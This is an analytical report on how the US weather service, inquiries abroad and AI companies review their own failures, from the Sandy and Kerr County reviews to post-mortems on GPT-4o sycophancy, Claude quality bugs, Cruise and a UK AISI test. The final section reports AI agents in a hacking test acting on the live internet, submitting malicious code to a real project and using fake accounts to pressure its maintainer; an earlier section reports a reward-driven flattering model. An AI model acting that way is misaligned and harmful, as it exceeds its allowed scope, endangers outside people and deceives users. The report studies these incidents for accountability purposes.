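In response to the Ida team's recommendation on flood watches, the agency could add severity labels, as the team suggested. It could instead choose another remedy, as the rules allow, such as better briefings for emergency managers, or conclude that it can't afford to change its software. The item could end up closed in all three cases, but a city official would see a different flood watch only in the first. Readers would therefore learn little from a count of closed items unless the agency also explained why it closed each one.

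The rules provide for internal reports on these items but do not require the agency to publish them. The contents page of the National Weather Service's *2017 Spring Newsletter* (2017) lists an item called "Status of Service Assessment Action Items", so the agency has published something on the subject at least once. A limited search found no completion rate for the whole programme and no running public list of what became of each recommendation. After Sandy, the agency's director told Climate Central that he intended to implement all 23 recommendations. When the report came out, NOAA counted one as done and promised an action plan for the rest.

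The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, does this more openly. Its web page for *National Weather Service* (2021), a review of the agency's reforms, gives the status of each recommendation and the reasons for it. GAO marked one recommendation, on listening to employees' concerns, as "Closed – Implemented". For another, on performance measures, it recorded what the Weather Service had told it in July 2023 and said it would keep checking. Anyone can see which recommendations remain unfinished, and GAO, not the Weather Service, decides whether each has been met.

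Under the 2016 rules, headquarters is supposed to look for repeated recommendations, find out why they recur and try to prevent it, but the search found no published results of that work and no outside audit of repeats. The Ida team did note that its concerns about tropical forecasting, including thin technical support and complicated processes that many forecasters had not had time to learn, resembled several findings from the assessment of Hurricanes Florence and Michael, which struck in 2018. It also found an apparent improvement: the earlier assessment had criticised conference calls about rainfall forecasts for coming too late in the local offices' working day, and the Ida team saw no sign of this problem.

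Outsiders cannot tell from a repeated finding whether the agency tried the earlier remedy and it failed, adopted a weaker one, or never had the money. The reason matters because the next team should propose something else if the remedy failed, but Congress needs to know if the agency could not afford it. After a death that a previous recommendation might have prevented, the victim's family could not readily find out whether the agency had closed that recommendation, or why.

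### Do reviews improve performance?

The best evidence that reviewing past performance helps comes from research on debriefings. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into an average effect. It pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and compared performance with and without a debriefing. The average effect was 0.67 standard deviations, which the researchers translate into an improvement of roughly 25%. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a debriefing did better than about three-quarters of those who did not. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and in real and simulated settings.

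Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review*, covered 61 studies and found a somewhat larger average effect of 0.79. They treated the review as a form of training and measured its effect on trainees' learning and performance.

These effects are large and support the weather service's two-hour debriefings fairly directly. A forecaster who discusses last night's warnings with colleagues and issues more the following week is in much the same position as the people in these studies.

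Studies of debriefings are weaker evidence for public reports. In a debriefing, the people who did the work discuss it themselves and soon get a chance to do something similar. Other people write a national assessment, which appears months or years later and often recommends new software, staff or policies that the forecasters on duty could not have provided. Most of its readers were not involved in the event and may never face one like it. Its effects also depend on managers and budgets, which matter little in a training exercise.

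Nobody seems to have tested the public reports in a comparable way. Doing so would be difficult because catastrophic storms are rare and differ greatly, and there is no control group of weather agencies that don't review their failures. The agency has judged the programme partly by its deadlines and its tracking of recommendations, but these measures cannot show whether later warnings worked better.

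Researchers could still test particular changes. For instance, if the agency adds severity labels to flood watches, they could show emergency managers watches with and without the labels and compare how the managers would prepare. Similar evidence would also help with tornadoes. The Commerce Department's inspector general, who oversees NOAA, published an outside evaluation by Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, and gave the agency 60 days to produce an action plan. *NWS failing to meet tornado warning standards, IG finds*, from E&E News, reports that one recommendation was to assess how tornado watches and warnings affect what people do.

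### The lapse since 2022

The national programme may have stopped. Alan Gerard, a former NOAA scientist who sat on the 2016 blizzard team, wrote in *Weather disasters provide lessons that could help reduce future impacts* (2026), a post in the newsletter Balanced Weather, that the agency had carried out no "agency level" evaluation since the flash floods in south-eastern Kentucky in July 2022. Gerard described a "complete breakdown" of the process and wrote that bureaucracy and politics were slowing the assessments before they stopped. In Gerard's account, the agency had been losing interest in evaluating its own services since the 1990s, when every regional headquarters had staff for the purpose.

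The National Weather Service's published reports broadly support the claim, but its Kentucky review, *July 2022 Significant River/Flash Flood in Southeastern Kentucky* (2023), was by its own description a regional assessment, not a national one. All five team members worked for the agency, one of them at the headquarters of the region under review, and none was a social scientist. A limited search found no national assessment more recent than the one on Ida. If there is none, no storm since 2021 has had a national assessment, and the gap is longer than Gerard suggests. One could still be under way, given how long Ida's took, but an assessment of a storm in 2022 or 2023 should have appeared by now. The search also found no reply from the agency to Gerard.

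Even before 2022, the agency left the review of some major disasters to its regions. The tornadoes of December 2021 directly killed 89 people, more than Ida's total, but received only a joint regional review. The National Weather Service's *NWS Joint Regional Service Assessment Dec 10 11 2021* describes the forecasts and warnings as "excellent" and the staff as having performed "exceptionally well". Warnings gave more than 19 minutes' notice on average, which is good evidence for the praise of the forecasts. But such warm self-praise after 89 deaths will make it harder for the agency to persuade outsiders that it searched thoroughly for faults.

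Regional reviews can still uncover serious problems. In Kentucky, where the floods killed 43 people, the National Weather Service team found that most of the deaths occurred in places with poor mobile phone coverage, where emergency alerts might never have arrived. Some people who did receive an alert ignored it because "it floods here all the time". The team also found that staff at the local forecast office did not fully understand which of their own flash flood warnings would trigger phone alerts, a dangerous gap that is easy to fix. The report came out in September 2023, almost 14 months after the floods.

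Informal reviews have continued too. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, the agency wrote an after-action report. According to the report, no meteorologists went to work alongside emergency managers during either storm "due to staffing". Judging by debriefing research, the discussion behind the report probably helped the forecasters who took part. But people in Florida learned of the shortage only because the local television station WPTV obtained the report through a public records request.

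After the Texas flood of July 2025 killed at least 135 people, members of Congress requested a federal review, which the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, not the weather service, conducted and made public. *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) describes itself as a snapshot of key actions rather than a comprehensive evaluation.

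## How independent are reviews of weather warnings?

The Commerce Department's inspector general did not need the weather service's permission to review the Texas flood, and the weather service could not edit the report. But the inspector general asked a narrower question than the weather service's own teams usually do. People who call for an "independent" review may mean that outsiders appoint the reviewers, that outsiders set the questions, that the reviewers control the text of their report, or that the reviewers can compel people to hand over evidence. A review can do well on some of these and badly on others.

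### How the agency's own assessments measure up

In its 2016 rules, the National Weather Service calls "independent review by outside experts" the hallmark of a service assessment. The way it appoints teams doesn't fit that description, because the directors of the regions under review help choose the team and experts from outside government have no vote. So "outside" means outside the affected offices, or at best outside the agency.

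The agency's reviews are somewhat more independent in their choice of questions. The affected regions help draft the charter, but teams normally have broad freedom within it, and the charter for the 2016 blizzard included some awkward subjects. However, if someone considers a question and drops it from the charter, readers of the final report may never find out.

The strongest protection for a review's independence is that its leader can refuse any edit to the report, although a senior official still has to sign it.

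The teams can't compel evidence from anyone outside the agency. They can get the forecast office's logs and interview its staff, but a county official, a broadcaster or the owner of a flooded campsite can decline to talk. Most people probably cooperate when asked whether a flood warning was clear, but they have less reason to when asked why they didn't act on it, especially if they expect a lawsuit.

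### The dispute over the Sandy review

The weather service nearly gave an outsider real authority in November 2012. Four days after Hurricane Sandy came ashore, Mike Smith of AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, argued in a blog post that the agency should not investigate itself. The following week, the agency called Smith and asked him to help lead the investigation. Smith (2012) wrote in *Hurricane Sandy* that his co-leader was to be Nezette Rydell, who ran the agency's Denver office. Freedman reported that no outsider had co-led one of the agency's investigations before.

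The team officially began work on Tuesday 13 November. On Thursday morning its members received an email ending the project "effective immediately" (Smith, 2012, *Hurricane Sandy NWS Assessment Terminated*). By then, Smith had collected hundreds of pages of material and had begun asking who decided not to issue hurricane warnings north of North Carolina, when, and why nobody reconsidered.

Over the next month, officials gave several reasons for the cancellation. One, given in the email, was that a larger review involving several agencies might take place. Laura Furgione, the weather service's acting director, told Freedman that forming the team had been "premature" and that she had neither seen nor approved a charter. The parent agency, NOAA, later described Smith's team as part of a "draft" proposal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sandy*. By December the weather service was also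 citing the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as Freedman (2012) reported in *NOAA Forms Hurricane Sandy Review Team, Again*.

*The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) explains that the Act generally applies when a federal agency sets up an advisory group with even one member who is not a federal employee. Such a group must file a charter with its agency, with committees of Congress and with two other federal bodies. Its membership must fairly balance different points of view. It must also announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. An agency that creates a group on its own authority must first explain why nobody else could do the work.

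A service assessment can hardly meet those conditions. Its members promise to keep quiet until the report comes out, and forecasters would probably say less about their mistakes in an open meeting. Making Smith a co-leader therefore forced the agency to choose between a public process it had never planned and a team that might be unlawful. A team of only federal employees avoided the problem because the Act does not cover such teams.

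Even so, the law does not fully explain the cancellation. The agency's own 2010 rules had allowed leaders from outside government. If its lawyers thought this was illegal, they had still left the rule in place for two years. The official explanations could all be true, since an acting director who first saw the plan in mid-November might have noticed the missing approval and the legal problem together. But the agency did not mention the law when it cancelled the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law was the reason or a justification officials found afterwards.

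Smith suspected a different motive. The team had learned that it could not visit the National Hurricane Center, and Smith told Freedman there was "a level of discomfort" about the team's questions. Many insurance policies make homeowners pay more of the cost themselves when a hurricane causes the damage, and Senator Chuck Schumer of New York had asked NOAA not to reclassify Sandy as a hurricane. In *The Sandy Saga Continues*, Smith (2012) leaned towards the theory that officials had played down the storm's status to spare coastal voters that cost just before an election.

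Smith offered no document or witness to support this theory. The agency said it wanted to avoid switching warnings in the middle of the storm, which is a more ordinary explanation. The senator's request shows that politicians cared about the classification, but not that they influenced the forecasters or ended the review.

The cancellation still invited suspicion. Paul Broun, who chaired a House oversight subcommittee, wrote to NOAA to ask why it had disbanded the team. He also wanted an assurance that any new team would be "truly independent" and have access to all the information and staff it needed, according to the House Science Committee's *Subcommittee Questions Termination Hurricane Sandy Assessment* (2012). NOAA announced on 29 November that it would hold an assessment after all. Smith (2012), in *For the Second Time*, noted that NOAA did not appear to have invited anyone from the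 original team.

The new leader was Peyton Robertson, who ran NOAA's Chesapeake Bay office. Four of the ten members worked for the weather service, three for other parts of NOAA and three for other federal bodies. NOAA excluded anyone who had forecast Sandy and said that this allowed for "an impartial and unbiased review". Smith (2012), in *Disappointing Sandy Assessment Strategy*, called that claim "ridiculous" because many members depended on NOAA for their pay. Smith also objected to having a leader from the fisheries service, who might not know "which rocks to turn over". The team did have meteorological expertise, since its technical lead came from NOAA's Storm Prediction Center.

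Smith's objection about pay was fair, but Smith was not neutral either. About eight hours before landfall, the chief executive of AccuWeather, Smith's employer, had publicly urged the agency to issue hurricane warnings. As co-leader, Smith would have been judging a decision that AccuWeather had opposed. An outside expert from the same industry may be a competitor, customer or critic of the organisation under review, and these ties can affect a report as much as a salary can.

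Some of the fears about the second review proved wrong. Smith reported, citing another letter from Broun, that NOAA had removed the missing hurricane warnings from the team's subjects and made its members sign non-disclosure agreements. NOAA replied that it expected confidentiality but had not required anyone to sign an agreement. Smith added this correction and acknowledged that the first team had worked under the same terms. The finished report did examine the warning decision and recommended changing the policy behind it. But the National Weather Service team's three subjects were warnings, websites and storm surge, and did not include whether Sandy was still a hurricane when it reached land, which Smith considered the most important question.

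There was a legal way to bring in outsiders. The statute, as published on the federal site govinfo, does not count a committee created by the National Academy of Sciences as an advisory committee. Smith had suggested an inquiry by the National Research Council, which belonged to the same group of institutions. It would have been slower and probably more expensive, but neither NOAA nor AccuWeather would have had to lead it. The agency instead chose teams drawn from government, and its 2016 rules made that arrangement permanent.

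### Two reviews of the Joplin tornado

On 22 May 2011 a tornado with winds of more than 200 miles per hour crossed Joplin, Missouri, and killed about 160 people. The federal weather service reviewed what happened, and so did the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency that develops measurements and technical standards and investigates some building failures.

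The weather service conducted its review at the regional level. Richard Wagenmaker, a meteorologist from its Detroit office, led the team. The director of the Central Region, which includes both Detroit and the office that had warned Joplin, signed the preface. The team visited Joplin from 7 to 9 June and interviewed nearly 100 people in all, more than 60 of them survivors. The National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment* (2011) is dated July, and the press was reporting its results by September.

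The agency had issued a warning for the city at 5.17 p.m., 17 minutes before the tornado touched down. Most of the residents interviewed did not take shelter when they first learned of the danger, usually from the city's sirens. They waited for confirmation, such as a television report, a second siren or the sight of the tornado.

The team found reasonable explanations for this. Joplin sounded its sirens for severe thunderstorm winds as well as tornadoes, so residents could not tell which threat they faced. The sirens also stopped after three minutes, and some people thought the danger had passed. One resident received nine signals before taking cover. A restaurant closed its doors, which made the threat seem real, but staff at a second restaurant nearby seated the resident and took an order.

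The team criticised its own agency, although it placed much of the problem outside the weather service, with local sirens and a complacent public, and called the local forecast office's work "exemplary". It concluded that severe weather warnings in general had lost some credibility with residents and that radar scans every five minutes were too infrequent to show how quickly the tornado was strengthening. It also noted that two assessments of tornadoes in 2008 had found many of the same problems in how people responded, and it recommended that the agency tackle them more aggressively. Wagenmaker said it was unclear whether the slow response had led to deaths, according to Claims Journal's *Many in Joplin, Missouri Ignored Initial Tornado Warnings* (2011).

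NIST worked under the National Construction Safety Team Act, which allows its investigators to enter a disaster site and demand evidence, by subpoena if necessary. Its team had five members, four from NIST and one from a NOAA laboratory. They collected building plans, photographs and videos, interviewed survivors, built a computer model of the wind across the city, and examined how a hospital, schools, large shops and houses performed. The final report by Kuligowski, Lombardo and colleagues (2014), *Technical Investigation of the May 22, 2011, Tornado in Joplin, Missouri*, is 490 pages long.

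| | National Weather Service | Kuligowski and colleagues, for NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | The region responsible for the local forecast office | NIST, with one member from NOAA |
| Power over evidence | Agency records and voluntary interviews | Legal powers to enter sites and demand records |
| Time from tornado to final report | About two months, by the date on the cover | About 34 months |
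| Main subjects | Warnings and how people responded | Wind, buildings, shelters, emergency communications, deaths and injuries |
| Result | Advice mainly for the weather service | 47 findings and 16 recommendations, many on building and communications standards |

NIST's wider scope mattered more than its extra time. A resident who heeded the warning and sheltered in a large shop could still die if the roof came off, and a review of weather warnings is poorly suited to examining that. NIST could examine both the warning and whether the building offered any protection. The weather service's review was still needed, because the agency could begin changing its warnings while NIST was still working on its wind model.

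NIST was independent of the weather service but not of the government, since NIST and NOAA both belong to the Commerce Department. The NOAA scientist also helped lead the part of the investigation that dealt with the tornado itself. NIST partly made up for this by using external peer reviewers and publishing a draft for public comment in November 2013 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *NIST Investigation of Joplin, Mo., Tornado Details Proposed Measures for Saving Lives*, 2013). According to NIST, the comments led to clarifications but did not change the main findings or any of the 16 recommendations. A service assessment gets its comments from inside the government before publication, so a resident who thinks the team has misunderstood the siren has no formal chance to say so.

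The law also prevents anyone from using the NIST report in a lawsuit for damages. This probably makes architects and shop owners more willing to cooperate, but a bereaved family that sues cannot use the most thorough account of the building where their relative died.

Neither body could force anyone to adopt its advice, but NIST had an established way to influence building rules through the organisations that write model codes and standards. In 2021 the American Society of Civil Engineers added tornadoes to its main standard on building loads for the first time, a change NIST had pressed for after Joplin. The weather service team had asked for simple warnings graded by likely impact, and by 2025 the agency was attaching labels such as "considerable" and "catastrophic" to its flash flood warnings. One forecast office used these labels during the Kerr County flood.

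### The Kerr County flood

In the early hours of 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River rose to more than 37 feet at Hunt, a small community in Kerr County, Texas. The flood killed 117 people in the county, 37 of them children. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published its review nine months later.

The objective of the inspector general's review was "to determine actions taken by NWS" before the flood. The review describes those actions in detail, with the time of each alert and telephone call, but mostly does not address whether the agency should have done something different.

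The local forecast office issued a flood watch at 1.18 on the afternoon of 3 July. At 1.14 the next morning it issued a flash flood warning for part of the county, including Hunt, and the warning went to mobile phones. The river at Hunt reached flood stage at about 3.00, so the lead time was 106 minutes, compared with the agency's goal of 65.

People in Kerrville, about nine and a half miles downstream, had much less time. The first warning to set off phones there went out at 5.34, and the river reached flood stage at about 6.00, a lead time of 26 minutes. The office had issued a river flood warning for Kerrville at 3.33, nearly two and a half hours ahead, but river flood warnings do not trigger phone alerts, and this one predicted only moderate flooding. If the inspector general had counted that warning, Kerrville would have easily met the goal, and the score would not have shown how many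 residents slept through it.

Forecasters also tried to telephone local officials. The river had no gauges upstream of Hunt on the fork that runs past Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, so the forecasters wanted someone on the spot to confirm what the radar suggested. They called the county's emergency management coordinator at 3.38 and 3.39 and got no answer. Between 3.40 and 3.43 they called the sheriff's office three times, and each call disconnected at once. Unable to reach anyone, they relied on radar and rain gauges and declared a flash flood emergency at 4.03, about an hour after the river reached flood stage at Hunt. They got through to the sheriff's office at 4.32, when staff were too busy with incoming calls to talk for long, and to the coordinator at 6.19.

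NOAA objected to how the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General used the 65-minute goal, arguing that it is an average for all flash flood warnings, not a minimum for each one. NOAA calculated that the local office had averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods over the whole period from 2 to 6 July. The inspector general's office replied that a single average would hide differences between communities and not represent what the public experienced.

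NOAA is right that some warnings can fall short even when the average meets the goal, because some floods develop faster than others. But the inspector general's point is more useful to a resident. Hunt and Kerrville average 66 minutes, which would just meet the goal even though Kerrville had only 26 minutes. A review should include both figures, because reviewers can use the average to judge the agency's overall skill and the local figure to find the people it failed to warn in time.

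Even the 106 minutes at Hunt need careful interpretation, because the local office labels all its flash flood warnings as at least "considerable" so that they reach mobile phones. This makes a warning of a catastrophe look like a warning of an ordinary flash flood, at least until forecasters upgrade it to an emergency. The Joplin team had found that people stop reacting to an alarm they hear too often. The inspector general mentioned the labelling practice without asking how it affected residents.

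The evidence came almost entirely from the agency. Investigators visited the local office, interviewed weather service officials and examined their records, but their account of the methods lists no interviews with county officials, camp staff or residents. The review therefore lacks the county's side of the unanswered calls and any evidence about who received the 1.14 alert and what they did next.

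The evidence that staffing was adequate has the same weakness, because it came from the people whose work was under review. Six of the local office's 27 posts were vacant, including that of the meteorologist who normally helps local officials prepare for emergencies. Staff told investigators that the vacancies had not affected their work that night, and the two lead meteorologists on duty from 2.00 to 7.00 thought two people had been enough. They may well be right, and the office did call in more staff later, but the agency had never assessed the risks created by the vacancies. The inspector general has opened a separate project on staffing across the country.

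The review contains no recommendations, so NOAA had none to accept or reject, and nobody can later check whether it followed through. An ordinary service assessment would have been less independent, but its team would have included a social scientist, interviewed local officials and recommended changes. According to Balanced Weather, the weather service has carried out no agency-level evaluation since the Kentucky floods of July 2022. The public therefore has an independent account of the agency's actions in Kerr County but no full review of why its warnings failed to save more people.

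### Inquiries in Britain and Spain

Britain combined internal and external review after the storm of 15–16 October 1987, which killed 18 people in southern England. The Met Office, the national weather service, had predicted severe weather several days ahead, but its forecasts on the final evening emphasised rain more than wind. It held an internal inquiry, and two independent assessors, a mathematician and a university meteorologist, scrutinised the findings. The recommendations led to more weather observations over the sea south and west of Britain and to better computer models. The Met Office also launched a national severe weather warning service the following year.

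This arrangement left the detailed work to people who understood the models, but did not let them make the final judgment on their own performance. It suited a failure that was mainly technical. Two assessors checking an inquiry's findings can spot a weak argument, but they are less likely to notice a subject the inquiry never raised.

The floods around Valencia on 29 October 2024 killed more than 220 people. Spain's weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest level, that morning, but the regional government did not send an alert to mobile phones until 8.11 pm, when many of the victims were already in the water or dead. A judge in Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, opened a criminal investigation. In March 2025 the judge named the region's former interior minister and a former senior emergency official as suspects, which in Spain is well short of a conviction. Regional and national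 politicians also set up parliamentary inquiries.

A court has far stronger powers than a service assessment. The judge in Valencia could call witnesses, obtain emergency call records and consult police and technical experts without the consent of the government that sent the late alert. These powers were valuable because the main dispute was what officials knew during the afternoon and why they waited.

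But a criminal court decides whether particular people broke the law, and its suspects have good reason to say as little as possible. If the delay came from a confusing procedure that no one person had created, a prosecution could end in an acquittal and leave the procedure in place. NIST's law on building failures does almost the opposite, giving up some accountability to learn more about causes. After a disaster with hundreds of deaths, a country may need both kinds of inquiry, and the technical one will work better if witnesses know what the court can use from it.

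### Proposals for a national board

Eric Sorensen, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, has proposed a bill to create a National Weather Safety Board, which would investigate weather disasters roughly as the NTSB investigates transport accidents. Alan Gerard, the former NOAA scientist who has criticised the lapse in national assessments, discussed the bill in Balanced Weather in 2026, supporting the idea but raising several objections to the details.

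A federal disaster declaration would be a main reason to start an investigation, but Gerard thinks this would produce far too many cases and still miss some of the most instructive ones. If a warning failed but the storm then turned away from a city, there would be no disaster, and the board might never review the failure. The weather service's own criteria can miss similar cases.

Gerard would also prefer a board that covered every natural hazard, including earthquakes and tsunamis, with a staff of physical scientists, social scientists and engineers. This makes sense because warnings for different hazards often reach people through the same phones and local officials. A board for all hazards would also keep a permanent staff busier in a quiet year than a weather board would.

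A harder problem is that state and local officials make many of the decisions that determine who survives. Gerard believes that county emergency management and the choices of private bodies such as Camp Mystic probably contributed most to the deaths in Texas. A federal board could investigate those decisions, but its recommendations would not necessarily bind the people who made them. The NTSB has the same limitation, so it relies on publicity and the quality of its work. That approach may work less well with thousands of county governments than with a few large airlines.

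The rival proposal is a National Disaster Review Board, which would examine all natural disasters and everyone involved in warning and recovery, including private companies. Mike Smith has campaigned for it since the Sandy dispute. In a comment beneath the Balanced Weather article, the proposal's author complained that Gerard had left it out even though it already met his objections, and feared that starting from scratch would cause more delay. Including private companies is an advantage because many people get their warnings from commercial apps and broadcasters. Smith's support is more notable because he made his career in private forecasting, an industry the board could investigate.

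Gerard suggests a permanent unit in the inspector general's office to check forecasts and evaluate the weather service. Creating it would not need an act of Congress. Gerard considers the Kerr County investigation effective and thinks qualified specialists could do such work regularly. The unit would be much more independent than the agency's own teams, but it would need a wider remit than the Kerr County investigators gave themselves, a duty to make recommendations, and people who could interview residents and local officials.

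The need for some replacement is growing because, according to Gerard, the weather service is reorganising in a way that will eliminate the role of its regional headquarters, which can hold reviews when the national office does not. When Gerard wrote, Sorensen's board had been proposed in a bill that had not yet become law, and the disaster review board had not been legally established.

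## How do AI companies and deployers review their own failures?

AI companies have no common rulebook like the weather service's Instruction 10-1606, so each company decides what to examine after a failure and how much to publish. Most of their published reviews are post-mortems, a format that comes from software engineering.

### The blameless post-mortem

Engineers write a post-mortem after an online service breaks down. Google's engineers, who helped spread the practice with their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), use post-mortems to record what happened, how it affected users, how staff fixed it, what caused it and what they will do to stop it happening again. In a "blameless" post-mortem, the writers assume everyone acted in good faith on the information they had, and look for faults in systems and procedures rather than in people.

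Suppose an engineer enters a wrong setting and takes a payment service offline for an hour. The reviewers would ask why the software accepted the setting, why nobody tried it on a few machines first, and why the alarm took 20 minutes to sound. They would turn each answer into a task, such as adding an automatic check, and assign it to someone. They would not blame the engineer, because people who expect punishment hide details that their colleagues need. The weather service's rule against faulting individuals has much the same effect.

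The method works well for outages because everyone agrees that the service should have been running. It is less suited to disputed decisions, such as whether to release a product that some staff had doubts about. Reviewers who assume good faith are also unlikely to ask whether a manager ignored a warning for commercial reasons, or whether the company misled a regulator. The people who run the service usually write the review, and they tend to know much more about its servers than about what happened to its users.

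### OpenAI and the flattering chatbot

OpenAI quickly reviewed the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The next day, it published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term user feedback and promised better training and wider testing. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this account "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison likened to a good outage post-mortem.

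The May account explains how the fault probably arose. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

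OpenAI's review also describes what testers noticed before the release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no pre-release test for it, so it had to weigh the favourable results against the staff's vague unease. It released the update because of those results, and a week later it called this decision "the wrong call".

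This admission is the most useful part of the review, because other companies face the same choice and could investigate a tester's unease before releasing a model. But OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts, what they wrote, who made the decision or whether there was pressure to release on time. Testers may have doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless, so without these details outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was careless or only looks that way in hindsight.

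OpenAI published no test scores or sample conversations either. It acknowledged that a model that validates doubts and encourages impulsive actions could affect people's mental health, but it did not report trying to find out whether this model had harmed anyone. Outsiders wrote about harm to users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode responded to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

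The weather service requires its recommendations to be trackable, and two of OpenAI's promises would meet that standard. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and publish the known limitations of even small updates. Its promise to value hands-on testing more would not meet the standard, because nobody could establish whether OpenAI had kept it. The most important commitment was to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. Outsiders would struggle to check this too, because they rarely hear about updates that a company decides not to release.

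OpenAI published sycophancy results in August 2025 in the safety report for GPT-5, so it followed through on at least some of the testing. A limited search found no later document in which OpenAI reported what it had done about each item on the list.

### Anthropic's three faults

Anthropic, which develops Claude, had a failure closer to an ordinary outage in August and early September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises three causes: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) points out that Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware, which made the service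 harder to run consistently.

The first fault began on 5 August, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, snowan's notes on Anthropic's post-mortem. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and published the post-mortem on 17 September. Most of the six weeks between the first fault and the post-mortem passed before Anthropic had noticed and understood the problem.

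McAllister's post-mortem for Anthropic gave more evidence than OpenAI had. It included a dated timeline and figures for how far the routing fault spread. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model. Anthropic also admitted that its own evaluations had not picked up the problems users were reporting, and that its privacy rules had slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations. Those rules protect users, so a company cannot simply abolish them to make reviews easier.

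In the post-mortem, Anthropic denied that it ever reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load. Willison welcomed the post-mortem's level of detail, and the technical explanation makes the denial more believable, but outsiders had no way to check it.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its live systems and better tools for tracing complaints. Seven months later, in April 2026, it published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces new complaints to three changes that affected its coding tool and two related products. The problems did not affect Anthropic's API for software developers, so they were not a simple repeat of the earlier ones. But the company again spent weeks investigating reports that answers had got worse, which suggests that its improved checks still missed some problems that users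 could see.

### Cruise and what it told regulators

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, built and operated robotaxis. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

The next day Cruise met regulators and tried to show them a video of the crash. Its staff did not point out the dragging and relied on the video to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted playback in some meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information.

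The company and its parent hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report appeared in January 2024, almost four months after the crash. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, including chat messages. An engineering consultancy, Exponent, separately examined the technical failure and found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which led the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

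A blameless post-mortem could have produced Exponent's finding and a software fix, but probably not the rest of the report. The lawyers described poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They compared staff messages with what Cruise told each agency to work out who knew about the dragging, and when. Engineers running a blameless post-mortem start by assuming good faith, so they have little reason to collect that sort of evidence.

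Under the definitions used here, this was an outside investigation but not an independent one, because the organisations under review chose and paid the lawyers. The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The lawyers had looked at whether individual leaders and employees set out to deceive, while prosecutors dealt with the company's legal responsibility for one written report, so the two conclusions do not flatly contradict each other. But anyone who read only the commissioned review would have formed a milder view of Cruise's conduct.

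Cruise accepted the report's conclusions and promised to reform. Its chief executive had already resigned, and the company dismissed several other leaders. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so nobody can judge whether the reforms would have lasted.

A limited search found no deployer's review from 2025 or 2026 that examines harm to a customer or bystander in similar depth. The closest is a review by a government body that lost control of AI agents it was testing.

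### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

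UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute published its *Incident Report* a week later. Investigators found that an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in ten of 122 runs. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The report is unusually frank about the institute's own part in the incident. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. They had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received such instructions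 in ten runs and tried the prohibited solution in seven. But the institute does not treat these errors as a full explanation, because the agent behaved similarly in some runs where the task was solvable.

Staff had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and the institute admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A weather service team would probably have pursued this management finding further by asking whose job it was to reconsider the risk and whether anyone had raised it. The published account does not answer either question. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter about the missing monitoring, telling Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring."

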